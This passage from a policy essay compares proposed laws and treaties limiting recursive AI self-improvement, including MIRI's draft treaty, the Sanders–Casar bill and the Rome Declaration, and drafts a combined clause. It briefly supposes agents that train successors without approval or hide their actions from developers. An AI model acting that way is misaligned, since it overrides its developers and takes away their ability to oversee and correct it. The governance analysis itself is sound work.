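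The recommendation to find out what companies are doing is easier to defend. OpenAI made a start by publishing its perplexity figures, and Cotra hopes other companies will follow. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had already called in September for common measurements and ways of reporting incidents. These would be much less burdensome than a slowdown, and governments need them before they can choose a baseline. If governments wait until progress is five times as fast, companies may no longer have comparable records from the years when it was slow.

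## What wording would bind a developer that approves everything?

A speed limit would bind a company whatever its board had approved, if governments could agree on how to measure speed. Other rules also bind a company regardless of what it approves. Some prohibit a whole kind of research or set a maximum capability, and others allow self-improvement only under conditions that someone outside the company can check.

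### A ban on AIs improving AIs

*A Narrow Path*, a plan published in 2024, proposes policies that its writers think could stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. One of its safety conditions is "No AIs improving other AIs". The condition makes no exception for approved work, so it would still apply if a chief scientist signed off.

When the plan appeared on LessWrong, a commenter doubted that this condition was worth including, arguing that it added little protection beyond the other three conditions and would be either too unpopular for governments to enact or, if they softened it, too weak to be useful. The commenter preferred a plan that burdened developers less and relied more on reacting to dangers as they appeared.

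The plan's writers replied that the policy covers only "found systems", meaning AI systems produced by mathematical optimisation rather than coded by people. A chess program is a found system if it learns to judge positions by adjusting its own weights over millions of games, but not if programmers write out every rule it uses to judge them. They said this definition left most harmless software alone and made the policy much cheaper.

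But ChatGPT is a found system too, as the reply to them pointed out, and so is nearly every other useful AI system today. The definition greatly reduces the number of programs the ban covers but does little to ease the burden on AI companies. Anthropic could no longer use Claude to write training code, though Claude now writes most of the code the company merges. Developers also use one model to produce or filter training data for another, which a strict reading would forbid.

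Lawmakers could make the strict version less burdensome by exempting AI tools whose work an engineer reviews. But a company could then have its engineers sign off on everything, which would in effect restore the approval qualifier, so the commenter's dilemma is real. The strict version does have one large advantage, because an inspector needs to know only whether a found system took part in the work, not how fast the work went or how well anyone understood it.

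Another commenter thought enforcement was the plan's main weakness. Regulators can watch large data centres, but that does not easily stop people from finding better algorithms.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would restrict research as well as chips. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* bans any training run of more than 10^24 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The limit for further training of an existing model is 10^23. Before a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the developer's government must send the training code to a new international agency, which can refuse permission, monitor the run or order a pause.

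These limits are low. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, which is four times the maximum. Under these limits, nobody could legally train another model on that scale, even though anyone can already download DeepSeek-R1.

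A limit on training would weaken as algorithms improved. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a legal training run could match DeepSeek-R1 after two years. MIRI would therefore also prohibit research that advances frontier AI or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues want these prohibitions to be as narrow as possible, and would draw on governments' experience of restricting nuclear and chemical weapons research. The prohibitions would depend on the subject of the research, so a company could not avoid them by having an engineer start each experiment.

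A government's consent would be no defence either. Each country would promise not to build superintelligence itself and to stop anyone on its territory from doing so. Under the treaty, a developer that broke the training limits without the agency's authorisation would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, whatever it said the run was for.

Under one surprisingly lenient provision, the agency's silence counts as approval if it does not respond within 30 days to a report of a medium-sized run. The agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes, but if it were overworked and missed one, it would have approved a run that nobody had examined. The Beijing line at least requires explicit approval.

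The research ban would be the hardest part to enforce. Under the draft, the agency monitors every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At full speed, 16 of these chips would need two years to carry out 10^24 operations, so nobody could quickly train a forbidden model on an unmonitored cluster. But they would need only about a week for 10^22, which is enough for a researcher to test many new algorithms on small models. Governments would have to learn about this work in other ways, for instance from whistleblowers.

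Scher and colleagues hoped to halt progress before AI could automate AI research. Their draft agreement would let people keep using existing AI, and companies now have models that already do much of this research, so that goal is harder to meet. The draft's definition of frontier methods also leaves out techniques that do not change a model's weights, such as better prompts, so agents might still be able to improve their instructions and tools.

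Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under a halt the world would give up some of AI's benefits, the United States would lose its technological lead, and inspections could expose sensitive information. They also see some risk of authoritarian abuse, though less than on the present course. They accept these drawbacks because they think developers are not on track to solve alignment in time, and that even a 10% chance of extinction is intolerable. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller, or that better-paced research would solve alignment, has much less reason to support a halt that could last for decades.

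China would also have to join the halt. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States would gain only about six months by pausing alone, and they concede that the political will for an agreement does not yet exist.

### A maximum capability

Governments could also leave research methods alone and forbid any system above a certain level of ability. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a US bill of this kind, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It defines superintelligence as AI whose abilities "match or exceed" those of people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity would also count. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

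Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gives a slightly different definition, a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. An AI exactly as good as people at research and many other tasks would be illegal under the first wording but legal under the second. The first might even cover models already in use, because some outperform human virologists on laboratory questions and match skilled people at carrying out experiments. A court would have to decide how many such abilities make "a broad range".

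The part about disempowering humanity is even harder to apply, because nobody can safely test whether a system could do it. MIRI's draft similarly defines superintelligence as AI that could destroy humanity, but in practice it relies on training limits that inspectors can check before the system exists.

*distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* gives a different argument for a ceiling. The more capable AI is when developers slow down, the more it can help with safety research. By default, they should stop raising its general capabilities at the lowest level where they can make it good enough at safety work, and then use it to solve alignment. This assumes that the risk below that level is fairly small compared with the risk above it. Companies would also be tempted to use the AI for capabilities research, because an AI that can do good safety research can probably do that well too.

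A ceiling doesn't limit a company's speed until the company reaches it, and because testing takes time, the company may be well past it before anyone can tell. If testers need two months to establish that a model has reached the ceiling, a developer moving at the past rate will have made two more months of progress by then. The approved programme in case 2, which goes five times as fast, will have made what would be ten months of progress at the past rate. A ceiling would therefore have to be lower, or come with a speed limit, to give the same protection against a fast company.

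Sanders and Casar's bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti reported that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

### Stopping only the leader

In June 2026, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested what he called an easy way to slow recursive self-improvement. The lab with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else would have access to it. Howard (2026) reasoned that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing, and that no lab could use its lead to gain a bigger one. He does not want to slow self-improvement, and would rather open it up to as many people as possible. He was arguing that a company that has the best model and says the world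 should slow down ought to start by restricting itself.

But the frontier would stop advancing only if everyone else stayed behind. Suppose the second-place lab used the leader's model to build a better one. That lab would become the leader and have to stop. The old leader could then use the new model to overtake it. The frontier would advance each time they changed places, although neither lab ever used its own best model. A leader could also continue with its second-best model, or keep its best one secret to keep it out of the rankings.

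Howard's rule is better at preventing one company from gaining too much power, a danger that approval does little to reduce. But it would also give careless developers the best model, including any ability it had to attack computer systems or help someone design a virus. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is a brief version of the first half of the rule and omits the second half.

### Bans that end when someone meets a condition

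In July 2026, a gathering of Nobel laureates and others at the Vatican adopted the Rome Declaration, which covers AI and nuclear weapons. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) states that "no organisation should initiate, and no government should permit" fully automated recursive self-improvement "without the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt such systems".

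A company could not meet this condition just by signing a form, because it would have to be able to stop its system, and inspectors could test that by ordering a halt without warning. But the condition would not require the company to use that ability, so the system could still improve at any speed. The words "fully-automated" also leave out case 2, where people still choose the goals, and a company might escape the condition by reserving one small task for a person. The declaration does call for governments and companies to make a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI possible, but it treats this as separate from self-improvement.

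Two organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines have since supported wording that makes no exception for approved self-improvement. On 24 September 2026, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society joined AI Safety Connect in urging governments to limit self-improvement "until it can be done safely". AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) bases this on speed, arguing that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond and that self-improvement would widen the gap. Companies currently set their own limits and judge whether they have reached them. The signatories want governments to turn those limits into a common threshold that independent experts verify.

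If governments started from OpenAI's Critical level, the common threshold would cover very fast progress as well as full automation. Case 2 could then cross it, no matter how many people had approved the programme. The signatories also want safety requirements to apply to models that a company uses only internally, which matters because a company might never release its automated researchers.

One of the signatories, Steve Omohundro, in 2008 called it hopeless to try to stop AI systems from improving themselves. The two positions are consistent because the statement is about restraining companies, while his warning was about restraining the systems.

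Three days earlier, 22 leaders and ministers had published a more cautious appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They included the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but nobody from the United States or China. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before deploying a model, and governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could verify compliance and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

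The leaders wrote that AI must stay under human direction, and noted warnings that its development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. So they mentioned the dangers of both autonomy and speed, but did not mention self-improvement and proposed no ban, ceiling or speed limit. Testing before deployment could also come too late if a company had already used the model to build its successor.

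In *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), a response from the Future of Life Institute, Brakel called the appeal and a recent proposal by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI for on-site inspectors "excellent first steps", but wanted immediate limits on self-improvement until research had made it safe. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, had already asked for such limits, and also wanted independent verification to replace self-reporting. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) describes independent verification as the demand the industry has resisted most consistently. The companies' offer to accept inspectors suggests that this resistance may be weakening, though inspectors would constrain developers much more if they could stop a training run instead of only observing it.

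A bill planned by the US congressman Ro Khanna would give outsiders that power. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes its ban on models that recursively self-improve, or that change their own core objectives or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier lab and report directly to the agency.

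This would stop a company from approving its own work, but an agency can give nominal approval too. Its staff might not understand the research, or a government afraid of losing to China might press them to say yes. Moving the decision outside the company helps only if the people who make it have enough expertise, time and independence to refuse.

### The missing conditions

These officials would also need to know what to look for. At an event held in October 2026 by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, Conitzer's working group had to specify when it would make sense to proceed with recursive self-improvement. The group's leader wanted a list of concrete, achievable conditions. One member could not imagine any reasonable list and declined to take part. The others were also sceptical, but over two sessions they filled a spreadsheet with conditions.

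Conitzer was struck by how much the conditions varied. They ranged from the fairly practical, such as reducing the world's vulnerability to cyberattacks, to the far more demanding, such as a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI with what is good for humanity. One condition, which Conitzer does not think was a joke, was that the new AI must not colonise most of the universe with space probes.

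Conitzer's explanation is that people had different futures in mind. Some imagined a much stronger version of today's AI that still worked mostly through computers and that better cybersecurity might contain. Others pictured AI that ran factories and robots but still reasoned in ways people could follow. The most extreme possibility was AI that understood the world in terms humans couldn't comprehend. Conitzer would like a clearer way to think about these outcomes before anyone proceeds.

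Without an agreed test of safety, a ban "until it can be done safely" could last forever, or end whenever officials came under enough pressure. But governments can start a ban before settling how it will end. The group thought several conditions would probably have to be met together, so a government could begin with those it knew how to check and keep the ban in place while experts argued about the rest.

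### One clause with two triggers

A rule can cover both autonomy and speed. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) proposes safeguards for when AI agents "significantly automate or accelerate" AI development, so either change would trigger them. It also notes that the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear, and its first recommendation is that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems.

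A prohibition along the same lines might read:

> 1. This rule applies whenever a developer, or an AI system it operates, trains a new frontier system, changes an existing one's weights or training, or otherwise makes one significantly better at AI research.
> 2. The developer is in breach if (a) no person registered with the independent authority chose that particular step, understood its purpose and main risks, and was able to stop it; or (b) the developer's best system is improving at more than three times the past rate fixed in the annex.
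> 3. A developer that completes two frontier systems less than 90 days apart must show that it has not breached 2(b).
> 4. The developer's approval is not a defence.
> 5. The authority may permit a step that would breach 2(b), for one named system at a time, after outside testers have examined the previous system. A lack of response from the authority does not count as permission.

Because paragraph 2 uses the word "or", either a lack of direction or excess speed is enough for a breach. If a breach required both, the clause would forbid only case 3, in which unapproved successors train one another very quickly.

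Paragraph 1 is broad because self-improvement may not happen inside a single model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* expects it to come from compounding gains in models, tools and the way agents work together. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* identifies a loophole in which two systems that cannot improve themselves might improve each other. The clause therefore covers everything the developer operates. The word "significantly" exempts an agent that saves a useful note for next time, but it does not apply to changes to weights or training.

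Under 2(a), the developer's own staff may still direct its research. They would have to choose and understand each step, so a board could not approve a year's models in advance without knowing what they would be. Inspectors could test the staff's understanding with comprehension audits like those Bodkin and colleagues propose. Registration prevents an employee from secretly ordering an improvement overnight and then counting as the human in charge. The authority cannot waive 2(a), because it could not know what it was permitting if nobody understood the step.

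The limit in 2(b) is a compromise. It is well below the fivefold speed of case 2, but no lower than the top of METR's range for Anthropic, so it would probably not force the fastest known company to stop immediately because of uncertain measurements. It is also generous. If the annex fixed the past rate at one doubling of task length every seven months, a company whose AI could handle 16-hour tasks in January could legally reach about 565 hours a year later, or 14 weeks of full-time human work, compared with about 52 hours at the past rate. Governments that took the dangers of speed more seriously would choose a lower limit.

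Because measuring capability takes so long, the 90-day provision puts the burden of proof on a fast developer. A company that produced five models in a year would complete one every 73 days, so it would have to justify its second. It could avoid this by making four larger models 91 days apart, but if it still made five years of progress in the year, it would breach 2(b) once someone had measured the gain.

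Developers could reasonably complain that they would be in breach even if an agent had hidden its actions from them. The rule is this strict because the developer gave the agent access to the training software and is in the best position to prevent a repeat. But a developer facing ruinous penalties might conceal the incident, so the authority should punish developers much less if they promptly report and reverse the change.

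Supporters of MIRI's treaty would object, correctly, that the clause lets developers continue towards superintelligence as long as they do so carefully. At the maximum legal speed, developers could make ten years of progress in 40 months. The clause gives people time to study each system and a reason to understand it, but it could not make superintelligence safe if alignment needed decades of work.

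### The rules and the four cases

The table applies each kind of rule to the four cases, assuming the company is at the frontier. "Leader only" means the rule forbids the work if the company has the top-ranked model and uses that model to do it.

| Rule | Case 1: small, unapproved | Case 2: fast, approved | Case 3: fast, unapproved | Case 4: ordinary pace, directed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
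| Approval rule (Beijing line) | Forbids | Allows | Forbids | Allows | Securing chips and weights |
| Rate cap or automatic stop | Allows | Forbids | Forbids | Allows | Disputes over measurement |
| Waiting period, or cap on computing power for AI-run research | Allows | Slows | Slows | Allows | Delays to harmless work |
| Ban on AIs improving AIs | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Loss of AI's help with AI research |
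| MIRI's draft treaty | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Loss of most new frontier AI, perhaps for decades |
| Capability ceiling | Allows up to the ceiling | Allows up to the ceiling | Allows up to the ceiling | Allows up to the ceiling | Loss of any benefits above the ceiling |
| Howard's rule | Leader only | Leader only | Leader only | Leader only | Giving rivals a dangerous model |
| Rome Declaration | Probably allows | Allows | Forbids unless people can monitor and halt it | Allows | Monitoring and a reliable off switch |
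| Ban until outsiders verify safety | Depends on the threshold | Forbids for now | Forbids for now | Probably allows | Delay with no clear end |
| Combined clause | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Allows | Audits as well as disputes over measurement |

Rules could easily miss Case 1, where an agent makes a small change to its own training. The change adds a week's worth of progress, which is far too little to trigger a speed limit, and one such change would hardly count as the fully automated process in the Rome Declaration. A verified threshold might also miss it if governments copied OpenAI's Critical level, though Khanna's bill might catch it. The draft treaty forbids it for an unrelated reason, which is that the improved version of a frontier model would exceed the limit on training.

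The Beijing line would allow the approved programme in case 2 because people consented to it, and the Rome Declaration would allow it because people still direct it. A waiting period or a cap on computing power would slow the programme but not stop it. The ban that lasts until outsiders verify safety would stop it only if the threshold covered fast research that people direct. If governments defined self-improvement strictly, as something AI does entirely alone, the company could continue.

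Nearly every rule addresses case 3, but forbidding it does not ensure that it won't happen. Agents that train successors without permission will not observe a waiting period just because the law requires one. The approval rule and the combined clause would make the company responsible for keeping control, and the Rome Declaration would require it to have an off switch ready. A rate cap forbids the same outcome, but a violation might go undetected until several generations had passed.

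In case 4, the rules differ in how much ordinary research they would disrupt. A strict ban on AIs improving AIs would take away the coding assistants that engineers use every day, and the draft treaty would prohibit the next model even if people wrote every line of code. Howard's rule would let the leader's engineers keep working, but only with weaker assistants. The ban until outsiders verify safety probably wouldn't affect this work, unless governments used the loose sense of self-improvement, which already describes what most frontier companies do.

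These measures burden different people. Securing chips and building an off switch mostly cost the developer money, and a careful company would want to do both anyway. A waiting period also delays the benefits of a better model for the people who would have used it, even if the model turns out to be harmless. Under a ceiling or a long halt, everyone gives up whatever more capable AI could have done for them, such as finding new medicines, in exchange for a lower risk of catastrophe.

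The combined clause would leave ordinary research legal but be expensive to enforce. The authority would need some staff who could question a frontier researcher about a training run and others who could measure a model's capabilities, and it would have to compete for them with the companies it inspected.
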